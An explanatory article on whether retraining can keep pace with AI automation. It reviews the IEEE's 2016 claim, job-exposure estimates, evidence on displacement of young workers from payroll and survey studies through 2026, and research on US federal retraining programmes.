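# Technological change outpacing workforce training as AI automates work

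## The IEEE's 2016 claim and the measures of job exposure

Machines have taken over parts of people's work since industrialisation began, and one common public response has been to retrain the affected workers. Governments, employers and colleges run courses for adults who have lost a job or whose job has changed. People have long worried that such courses may not keep up with automation, and the worry has grown because AI systems now do office and professional work that earlier machines did not do. Economists study separately how much work a technology could do, how many people lose jobs to it, what those people would have to learn, and how long the learning takes.

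Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) briefly states the worry that technological change is outpacing workforce training. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with more than 400,000 members that also writes technical standards, released it in December 2016 as a draft for public comment. Committees with over a hundred members between them wrote its eight sections, which ranged from general principles to autonomous weapons and law. Each committee listed "issues", gave brief background on each and proposed "candidate recommendations". The Economics/Humanitarian Issues committee listed nine issues, of which five concerned automation and employment, two the fair distribution of technology and the handling of personal data, and two the position of developing nations.

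The fourth employment issue, on page 83, is titled "Technological change is happening too fast for existing methods of (re)training the workforce." In a two-sentence background, the committee wrote that the pace of change would heavily influence the structure of employment and that preparation should therefore be "proactive and not only reactive". It recommended making workers more adaptable through training programmes open to anyone, whether employed or between jobs, with special attention to the low-skilled. Employers could sponsor the programmes privately, or public bodies could offer them free. The committee also called for fallback strategies for workers whom retraining cannot help, but did not name any.

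The committee cited no sources for any of this, though two of the neighbouring employment issues come with a reading list. It also gave no figure for the pace of change, and did not say which training methods "existing" refers to or estimate how long they take. Calling this the IEEE's claim is shorthand, because according to a disclaimer in IEEE's *Executive Summary* of version 2, the recommendations come from committee members and do not represent the organisation's position.

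The issue remained in later versions. Version 2 followed in December 2017, according to IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, and Robotics Law Journal (2018) reported that it still described technological change as too fast for current methods of training and retraining. The final text, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition (2019), moved the issue to a chapter on sustainable development and gave it a longer title, which began with AI "changing the nature of work, disrupting employment". Its expanded recommendations included regulations to hold corporations responsible for the retraining that their own automation makes necessary, tax incentives for training, and public policies to assure the "survival and well-being" of displaced workers for whom retraining does not work.

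As evidence, the First Edition quoted a White House estimate that automated vehicles exposed 2.2 to 3.1 million US jobs over two decades. It also quoted World Bank estimates that machines could automate 85% of employment in Ethiopia, 62% in Argentina and an average of 57% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These figures estimate how much work machines might do, but they don't measure the training side of the title's comparison, such as how long retraining takes or how often it succeeds.

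### Four premises and their terms

The claim holds only if four things are true. Machines must be able to do much of the work people do now. They must displace workers within years, not generations. The displaced workers must lack the skills they need for other jobs, since someone already able to do a similar job needs a vacancy more than training. And existing training must be too slow, too small or too poor to supply those skills in time. These premises can fail separately. For example, if machines could do half of all work but employers took forty years to install them, ordinary schooling and retirement would absorb most of the change.

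Much confusion in this field comes from using its terms interchangeably. A task is a unit of work within a job, such as checking an invoice or calming an angry customer, and automation usually takes over tasks before it takes over whole jobs. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, which does not determine whether the job will disappear. Displacement is the loss of work by people whose tasks machines take over, and a displaced worker is someone who loses a job this way. Reinstatement is the appearance of new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. Retraining means teaching an adult the skills for a different job, or for the same job after its tasks have changed. Job-search assistance means helping people find and apply for vacancies, without teaching them a trade.

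Of the four premises, researchers have measured the one about exposure most often. Their estimates for the United States range from under a tenth of jobs to nearly half, mostly because the teams counted different things.

### Scoring whole occupations

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) provided the estimate that framed the debate in 2016. The IEEE chapter lists it among its resources, though on page 88, under an issue about inequality between developed and developing nations. Before Frey and Osborne's paper, economists tended to treat rule-following work as the part computers could replace, and rated jobs by routine task intensity, a measure of how far a job follows explicit rules. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning meant automation was no longer limited to such work. They thought that, with enough data, computers could take on almost any task outside three "engineering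 bottlenecks": perception and manipulation in untidy surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

To quantify that idea, they started from O\*NET, a database made for the US Department of Labor that describes what each occupation involves. After merging some entries and dropping others for lack of data, they had 702 occupations, which covered about 138 million jobs. They then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label the 70 occupations they felt surest about, reading the task descriptions and giving each occupation a 1 or a 0. A 1 meant that state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data.

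For the other 632 they needed a rule. They picked nine O\*NET variables that stood for the bottlenecks:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions, for perception and manipulation;
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts, for creative intelligence;
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others, for social intelligence.

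A statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier then learned to predict the 70 labels from the nine values. It gives each occupation a hidden "automatability" value *f*, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability with the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an *f* of 2 gives 0.88. Unlike a simple linear model, the classifier can capture cases where one variable matters only when another is high.

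The researchers tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the rest, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is chance, while ordinary logistic regression scored 0.827. This is a good result, but it shows only that the model could reproduce the researchers' own opinions. The calculation used no records of jobs that machines had taken over, and hardly any could have been included in 2013 because the technology was too new.

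Finally, Frey and Osborne applied the model to all 702 occupations and sorted them by probability of automation. Occupations above 0.7, which they called high risk, held 47% of US employment. Those between 0.3 and 0.7 held 19%, and those below 0.3 held 33%. The famous 47% is therefore the share of US workers whose occupations were rated as probably automatable by a model trained on 70 expert guesses. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs automation would remove. Their calculation left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance, and the possibility that machines would take some of a worker's tasks and leave time for others.

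Other researchers applied the American scores to other countries, assuming that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. Their estimates were about 35% of jobs in Finland and 59% in Germany. The World Bank percentages that the IEEE later quoted are also based on Frey and Osborne's scores, so the First Edition's evidence on developing countries is less independent than it looks.

### Scoring individual jobs

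Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected to giving each occupation a single score. Such a score does not capture how different the tasks of two people with the same job title can be, or how tasks change within an occupation. Those changes had accounted for most of the adjustment to earlier waves of computers.

They used PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills that asks individual workers what they do on the job. They first assigned each American respondent the Frey and Osborne scores of the occupations that matched the person's job, usually several because the survey records occupations only in broad groups. They then estimated how those scores varied with the tasks people reported and with education, income, sector, firm size and other traits. They gave more weight to the candidate scores that best fitted each person's answers, estimated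 again, and repeated the two steps until the weights settled. They used the final equation to give each worker an individual score, and could apply it to respondents in other countries.

Under this method, 9% of US jobs were at high risk, compared with 47% under the older one. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria.

Frey and Osborne put cashiers in the high-risk class because the occupation as a whole scores low on negotiation, originality and their other measures, so every cashier in the country counts towards the 47%. The survey method can distinguish a cashier who scans goods all day in a large supermarket from one in a small hardware shop who also advises customers, deals with complaints and trains new staff. It would tend to give the hardware shop cashier a lower score, perhaps low enough to drop out of the high-risk group. Arntz and colleagues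 found that even in occupations with very high scores, workers commonly did at least some tasks that are hard to automate, often face to face with other people.

The 9% estimate builds on the 47% estimate, and both rest on the same 70 expert labels, so the lower figure should not be treated as the true one and the higher as a mistake. Both also depend on the cutoff for high risk, which is 0.7. A method that moves many workers from just above the cutoff to just below it will greatly reduce the high-risk share but change the average risk little. Jobs that keep a few human tasks can still be lost. For example, an employer with ten cashiers could automate the scanning and keep three people to give advice and handle complaints, cutting seven jobs even though none of the ten was fully automatable.

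The two studies' agreement may matter more for the IEEE's recommendation than their differences. Frey and Osborne found that the probability of automation fell steeply as wages and education rose. *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*, the German institute ZEW's announcement of its task-based study, also reports that workers with low qualifications face stronger pressure. The IEEE committee's 2016 request for special attention to low-skilled workers was consistent with the best-known measures at the time.

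### How the 2013 forecast has fared

The 47% estimate is close to untestable because of its wording. Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and two decades from 2013 end in 2033. The United States had more people in work in 2025 than in 2013, which does not refute the estimate because it concerned what machines could do. Frey and Osborne had declined to forecast total employment.

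Frey and Osborne's predictions about the order of events are easier to check, and they have held up poorly. They expected automation to first replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff, and much factory labour. Progress would then plateau while engineers worked on dexterity, and creative and social work would be automated last. They doubted that computers would soon manage a subtle joke, noted that chat programs still failed to pass for people, and counted mathematicians among the safer occupations because the job involves developing new principles. Language models now write fluent prose, hold long conversations and prove new theorems. Office support has turned out to be exposed, much as Frey and Osborne said, but computers overcame two of their three bottlenecks, creative and social work, well before they expected.

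Anyone who used the 2013 ranking to guide training would have moved people out of warehouses and towards writing, design and analysis. If experts can be wrong about which skills will stay scarce only ten years ahead, faster courses are only part of the answer, because even a quick, well-taught course can prepare people for the wrong job.

### Exposure to language models

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new measure for capable language models, again using O\*NET but scoring tasks instead of occupations. A task counted as exposed if access to a language model would let a person finish it in half the time or less with no loss of quality, a less demanding test than whether a machine could do the job. Human annotators and GPT-4 each applied the same rubric, rating tasks as unexposed, directly exposed (a chat window is enough), or exposed only with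 additional software built around the model, such as a tool that searches a firm's own records.

They then added up the tasks in each occupation in three ways. The strict version counts only directly exposed tasks. The middle version adds half of the tasks that need extra software, and the broad version adds all of them. If a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four need extra software, its exposure is 20%, 40% or 60%, respectively.

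On the middle version, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. In the work as published in the journal *Science* in 2024, simple access to a language model affected over half the tasks in only 1.8% of jobs. That share rose to just over 46% when the estimate included software that developers had built or would probably build around the models.

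That last figure is close to Frey and Osborne's 47% only by coincidence. Theirs covers people in occupations that machines might take over completely, while this one covers jobs in which a tool might halve the time needed for most tasks. Exposure to language models also tends to rise with pay, whereas the older risk scores fell with it. Taken at face value, this weakens the case for the IEEE's emphasis on the low-skilled. A training system built around people with little schooling would miss many of the accountants, programmers and analysts whose tasks are now the most exposed, although those workers may also find it easier to learn something new.

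All of these scores are judgements about what is possible. Observed exposure is instead based on records of how people use AI. The AI company Anthropic began publishing such records for its model Claude in 2025. Handa, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, sorted millions of conversations by the O\*NET task that each most resembled. In about 36% of occupations, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. People worked with the model in 57% of cases, by asking, checking and revising, and handed the task over in the other 43%.

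In March 2026 *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, by Massenkoff and McCrory, also at Anthropic, used these records to score each occupation. A task counts only if people use Claude for it often enough at work, and it counts for more if they hand it over to Claude than if they work on it with Claude. Computer programmers scored highest, with about 75% of their tasks covered. For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, the Eloundou measure would put 94% of tasks within reach of language models, while observed use covered 33%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders, had no measurable exposure.

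The gap between 94% and 33% matters to the IEEE's comparison of speeds because people could train while it closes. It is hard to say how much time they have, because the records cover one company's product, whose users include an unusual number of programmers, and exclude the use of competing systems. The records also predate the models of late 2026, so the observed shares are probably too low by now.

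The IEEE's claim about exposure is well supported, though the exposed workers are largely different people from those the committee had in mind. The scores are much less useful for predicting what happens to these workers. Frey and Osborne, for example, placed paralegals and legal assistants in the high-risk class and lawyers in the low-risk class, and expected the automation of legal research to help the lawyers. Suppose a search through old cases falls from ten hours to one. The lawyer can take on more clients or charge less. The paralegal, who spent most of the week on such searches, may have no job left unless the firm finds them new work, such as checking the machine's results. Both jobs include the exposed task, but the effect on each depends on how much of the job remains without it and whether clients buy more legal work once it costs less.

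## Displacement of workers and what AI has done to employment so far

An hour saved on legal research can cost a paralegal a job and bring a lawyer more clients. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, set out a model that adds up such gains and losses across an economy. In the model, producing anything means completing a set of tasks, and either people or machines do each one. Technology changes the demand for labour in three ways:

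- The displacement effect: as machines take over tasks, a smaller share of the value of output goes to wages.
- The productivity effect: machines do those tasks more cheaply, customers buy more, and employers need more people for the tasks that remain.
- The reinstatement effect: new tasks for people raise the share going to wages again.

Suppose production takes 100 tasks, each worth an equal share of output, and people do 70 of them. Wages then make up 70% of output. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the share falls to 60%. Total wages are that share multiplied by output, so output must grow by about 17% (70/60) to keep them level. Ten new tasks for people could also replace ten that machines do, which would bring the share back to 70% without any growth.

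Automating ten tasks is unlikely to raise output by 17%. If machines do those tasks 30% more cheaply than people, total costs fall by only about 3%, because the tasks are a tenth of the work. If output then grew by 3%, total wages would still be about 12% lower than before. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker can therefore reduce wages more than a much cheaper one, because both displace the same people but the much cheaper one brings more growth.

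Acemoglu and Restrepo also used industry data to estimate the size of these effects in the United States. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Weaker reinstatement matters for retraining because it leaves displaced workers with fewer new tasks to train for.

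### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

Economists can't tell from the model which effect is largest, so they have looked for cases they can measure. Industrial robots are a good case because an industry federation has counted them by country and industry since the early 1990s. Industrial robots are machines that run without an operator and that people can reprogram for different manual jobs, such as welding, painting or packing.

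Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared US commuting zones, which are groups of counties that form a local labour market. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, because the International Federation of Robotics does not count robots by locality. For each of 19 industries, they multiplied the growth in robots per worker by the industry's share of the zone's employment before the robots arrived, then added the results. For example, if a fifth of a zone's workers made cars, and carmakers added ten robots per thousand workers, the industry would contribute two robots per thousand workers to the zone's exposure.

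An American industry might also buy robots because of problems such as bad labour relations, which could themselves eliminate jobs. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them, which should mostly reflect improvements in the technology. They also checked that the more exposed zones had not already been following a different trend between 1970 and 1990.

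Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a US commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure to robots. For the whole country, they estimated that wages fell by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot. The national effect is smaller because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and from the profits. It is also less certain because it depends on the model's assumptions about trade between zones.

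The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so these figures also roughly describe the total effect of robots over that period. Factory areas and routine manual jobs bore most of the losses, though local construction, shops and personal services lost work too. If the losses had been spread evenly, a fall as slow as 0.2 points in 14 years would hardly have strained a national training system.

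Germany had far more robots per worker, yet its total employment did not fall. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to German social security records for 1994 to 2014, which track individual workers. Robots reduced manufacturing jobs there too, but by about half as much, and new jobs in services fully made up for the loss. Earlier research across several countries, cited in the paper, also found no effect on total employment.

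Most of the German adjustment fell on young people, who started their careers in services instead of factories. Young people in exposed areas also moved away from vocational training and towards universities. Existing workers in exposed industries became more likely to stay with their employer, usually by moving to new and better-paid tasks in the same plant, which presumably required some on-the-job training. Job losses in manufacturing were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. The same machines had different effects in two countries, so the number of people who need retraining depends on employers and institutions as well as on the technology.

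Dauth and colleagues found that workers forced out of their plants typically earned less afterward and did not easily recover. Research on displaced workers since the early 1990s has also found that losing a job can lead to large losses of earnings.

### Payroll evidence on generative AI

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

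The study found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the group of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the pace of the less exposed jobs (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

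This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before. That rate fell at least as much as it did for young workers in the least exposed occupations. Base pay diverged little, although the records exclude bonuses, overtime and shares, which employers might have adjusted.

The gap also depended on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude use to score occupations by how often people hand tasks over to the model and how often they work with it. In occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over, employment growth for young workers was about 10 percentage points lower. Working with the model had no such association, and for workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with slightly faster employment growth. This is roughly what the task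 model predicts if displacement outweighs productivity gains in some occupations but not in others.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early descriptive findings and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations, and the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they accounted for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

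Adjusting for education made a larger difference. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have disrupted what recent graduates learned. Before any adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points and left it only weakly significant. The researchers note that this could remove part of AI's real effect, since language models are good at the formal, written knowledge that colleges teach. Education cannot be the whole explanation, because exposed occupations with few graduates also shrank while unexposed ones grew. In those occupations the gap extended to workers up to age 30, so experience may give less protection to people without degrees.

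Exposed occupations had also followed an unusual path before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in these occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and it has since dropped about 30 points from that peak. The first 13 points of that drop reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022. The remaining 17 came afterwards and are hard to explain as a return to normal.

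The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Between 2022 and 2024, the most and least exposed groups differed by about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey. The survey estimate was not distinguishable from zero. ADP's sample leans towards larger firms, and some young people may have found work at small firms outside it. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country.

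### Other evidence of weaker hiring

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, compares college majors instead of occupations. It scores each major by the exposure to AI of the jobs that its recent graduates typically took before language models spread, so the scores aren't affected if later graduates avoid exposed jobs because of AI. It then compares the employment and earnings of new graduates before and after late 2022. Among the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

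Slower hiring also lengthens unemployment for experienced workers. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing or leaving jobs any faster.

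*Generative AI*, an October 2026 paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar combination in France. Permanent hires of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but so did the number of contracts that ended. Total employment did not clearly differ between firms that reported heavy use of AI and other firms.

The share of young workers can fall even when young people have not lost work. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. It counts a company as an AI adopter if its advertisements mentioned using generative AI, and compares the company's foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. Studying affiliates abroad helps separate the effect of AI from local conditions that might have led a company both to adopt AI and to change its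 hiring.

The affiliates of adopters ended up with a smaller share of junior staff, mainly because they employed more senior people. Total employment may have grown modestly. If a firm goes from 50 juniors and 50 seniors to 50 juniors and 75 seniors, the junior share falls from 50% to 40% although no junior has lost a job. The pattern across countries is therefore less alarming than the American payroll figures, in which the number of young workers in exposed occupations fell.

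### Studies that find little or no effect

The first large study of the 2026 graduating class found no jump in unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, focusing on June to August, when new graduates enter the job market and their unemployment rate is normally about two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

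Unemployment among young graduates in summer 2026 was not unusually high compared with the four previous summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do from home.

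Yale University's Budget Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment in an analysis dated 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations also had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

Claims for unemployment insurance show layoffs more directly. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matched claims in California to the AI exposure of each claimant's occupation. It found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and in technology industries. These increases are the best evidence so far of AI displacing people who already had jobs, although technology firms had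 other reasons to cut staff after growing during the pandemic.

AI may explain part of the weak job market, but research from two regional Federal Reserve banks indicates that something else is also making work harder to find. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Dallas bank, found that exposure to AI was associated with employment declines only among younger workers, and inferred that AI had raised overall unemployment only slightly. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), from the Richmond bank, found that the rate at which unemployed people find work fell most for those with stable work histories in exposed occupations, but that less exposed workers accounted for about half of the total decline since mid-2023.

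### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between hiring and employment. A firm might have 100 junior analysts and replace the 30 who leave each year. If it starts to use AI and hires only 20, hiring falls by a third, but the number of analysts falls by just 10% in the first year. A study of layoffs would not detect either decline. New graduates without a work history generally cannot claim unemployment insurance, so the Californian claims data would also miss the people the firm did not hire.

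Fairlie and Wu measure unemployment, so an accounting graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed in their data. For the same person, the payroll records show one fewer worker in an exposed occupation, and the Census Bureau study shows a graduate with lower earnings. All three results could be correct, which would mean that AI has made first jobs worse for some graduates but left few of them without any work.

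An effect on a small group can also be hard to see in national totals. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. If their employment in those occupations had kept pace with the rest, the sample would have had at most about 1.2% more jobs. An economy-wide comparison can easily miss a difference that small, especially if it uses a survey that includes few young people in any one occupation.

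Fairlie and Wu pool graduates of all subjects, so steady hiring of nurses and teachers could mask job losses among computing graduates. They also compare 2026 with the previous four years. If AI had already reduced hiring by 2024 or 2025, as the payroll data would imply, those years are a poor baseline, and a gradual decline would not appear as a sudden change in 2026. Their result is still evidence against a sudden collapse in demand for graduates that summer, which some business leaders had predicted.

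Differences in sample size and definitions do not explain every conflict between the studies. Kaymak found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, while Yale's analysts found no connection between AI use and unemployment. This may be because Kaymak ranked occupations by what AI can do and Yale ranked them by how much people use it, and those rankings can differ widely. But if unemployment has risen more where AI is capable but little used, AI is less likely to be the cause.

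The second premise of the IEEE's claim was that machines displace workers within years. As of mid-2026, this has not happened to the workforce as a whole. The strongest evidence for it comes from people starting out in office jobs exposed to AI, where a sizeable gap opened in less than four years, though how much of it AI caused is uncertain. That is fast compared with the 14 years covered by the robot data, but the office figures follow young people in particular occupations, while the robot figures follow whole local populations.

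The retraining that the IEEE committee described is also poorly suited to this kind of loss. The committee wanted courses for people who were employed or between jobs, but a 23-year-old who cannot get a first job is neither. They may already have the formal knowledge a course would teach but lack the experience that only a job provides. EconoTimes reported that the former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm has asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared. If employers stop hiring beginners, they also stop training them, and public programmes would have to provide years of supervised practice as well as classes.

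## Whether workers can be retrained, and how fast

An occupation can shrink without anyone retraining, as long as it shrinks no faster than people leave it. Suppose 10 million people work in declining occupations and 3% of them, or 300,000, retire each year. If demand for their work also falls by 3% a year, employers only have to hire fewer newcomers. If it falls by 10%, a million jobs disappear in the first year. Retirements offset 300,000 of those losses, and 700,000 people must find different work.

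In the United States, most federal money for retraining comes through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA). Its programmes for low-income adults and laid-off workers issue about 200,000 training vouchers a year, according to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026). Even if every voucher went to people in the declining occupations, vouchers and retirement together could absorb a fall in demand of at most 5% a year. Some of the 700,000 workers could move into similar jobs without a course, but WIOA also has to serve people who lost work for reasons unrelated to technology.

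The vouchers cost about $500 million in total, or $2,500 each, which covers more of a short course than of a degree. Truck driving, the job that WIOA trainees most often move into, typically takes a month or two to learn. Federal rules require at least 75 hours of training for nursing assistants. Licensed practical nurses usually train for about a year and registered nurses for at least two. Most registered apprenticeships last between one and several years, though apprentices earn wages throughout. Many of these courses are short enough to keep up with a decade-long decline in jobs, so the number of places limits retraining more than the length of the courses does.

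### How fast AI has entered workplaces

The share of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in mid-2024 to 45% in spring 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey data in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey, puts the figure for August 2026 at 40.5%, though one lower reading may be noise. It also shows that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Gallup's estimate is somewhat higher, at 50% of employees in February 2026, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*.

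Most of this use is light. Only 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, according to a study by Gallup and two partners that Chalfant (2026) reported in October in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*. Companies have adopted AI more slowly than their staff. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of firms that had adopted it by the end of 2025 at about 18%. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them.

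In August 2026, workers spent 5.3% of their hours using generative AI, which saved them about 2.1% of their hours, according to Harvard University. Even if employers had turned all of that saving into job cuts, the jobs lost over nearly four years would have been fewer than one year of retirements in the example above. Savings are much larger in some occupations, though, and use is becoming more frequent. According to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week, for work or anything else, rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

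### Why some transitions take a generation

Workers may be slow to move even when there are enough courses. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) argue that economies adjust slowly when a new technology requires skills far from those most workers already have. They compared two periods in the United States, using census data on men.

After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for machinists, toolmakers and other factory workers. Employment in these occupations grew quickly relative to others, and older and younger men moved into them to a similar extent. From 1980, information and communications technology raised demand for workers such as scientists, managers and instructors. Their relative wages rose fast between 1980 and 2000, but their relative employment grew only after 2000, and all of that growth came from younger workers.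 Their tasks also differed more from those of other workers than factory tasks had in 1900.

Their model traces the difference to whether existing workers' skills carry over to a new technology. Firms can use two technologies, and an innovation makes one more productive, which raises the wages of people who work with it. If existing workers' skills carry over, many switch and the extra supply of labour holds wages down; otherwise, few switch and wages stay high. Young people choose what to learn according to the wages they expect over a whole career, so high wages draw them towards the new work. Employment in that work then grows only as fast as young people replace older workers. If a career lasts 40 years, for example, only about a quarter of the workforce will have chosen what to learn within ten years of the innovation.

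In the model, a single elasticity represents existing workers' ability to switch. With an elasticity of 3, a 10% rise in relative wages brings roughly 30% more labour from existing workers into the improved technology, while with an elasticity of 0 it brings none. An elasticity of 0 fits the computer period, and a larger one fits the factory period. Raising the elasticity from 0 to 3 removes about a third of the welfare loss caused by slow adjustment.

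People in the model choose their skills only at the start of their careers, so the model cannot show whether retraining would raise that number. It is also uncertain which period AI will resemble. Many people can use a language model by writing ordinary sentences, which takes less new skill than using a computer did in 1980. But an office clerk who has to become a nurse must learn many new skills. The model also depends on young people making the change, which they can do only if employers hire beginners, and employers in AI-exposed occupations have been hiring fewer of them.

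### Two studies of federal retraining

WIOA's records include participants' earnings, and sometimes their occupations, before and after they take part. Two recent studies of these records seem to contradict each other.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, found that training pays well. They matched each trainee with a similar person who, in the same year, received only job-search assistance and came from an occupation with similar exposure to AI. If a trainee's quarterly earnings rise by $2,000 and the matched person's rise by $1,000, the return to training is $1,000 a quarter. This matching addresses an old problem in research on training. People often enrol after an unusually bad spell and would recover some of their earnings without it.

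The study has since grown to cover 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the return rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and less to courses that teach skills for working with AI. The most common exposed jobs among the trainees included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025). Few of the workers from exposed occupations were programmers or analysts.

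The first version, from August 2025, used data up to 2023 and emphasised different results. In it, the average return for exposed workers was $1,470 a quarter, about 15% of what participants had earned before training. Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than exposed workers who chose more general training. In that version, Hyman and colleagues linked the gains to the tight job market of the most recent years, when a certificate may have counted for more because employers were short of applicants. Both explanations could be correct. But if the return depends on a shortage of workers, it would shrink during mass displacement, when people would need training most.

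The August 2025 estimates use 108,215 of about 1.67 million periods of training. Many records lacked occupation codes, and the researchers kept only people with earnings in every quarter they observed. The results therefore show how much more trainees earn once they are back in work, not whether training helps people find work. Caseworkers also decide who can train and may choose people who seem likely to succeed. Matching on recorded traits cannot fully correct for this.

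Jacobs and Canedy studied 23 million completed periods of participation in WIOA programmes from 2017 to 2023. Only about 5% included any training, and most of the rest were lighter help such as job matching and career counselling. They scored participants from −1 to 1, where 0 means no change. Half the score reflects the change in wages, and half reflects whether the new job involves less routine mental and manual work than the old one. The median score was 0.01. Where the records were complete enough, 27% of participants stayed in the same occupation and 45% returned to the same industry. Jacobs and Canedy concluded that WIOA can help vulnerable workers recover their wages but rarely moves them into jobs that are safer from automation.

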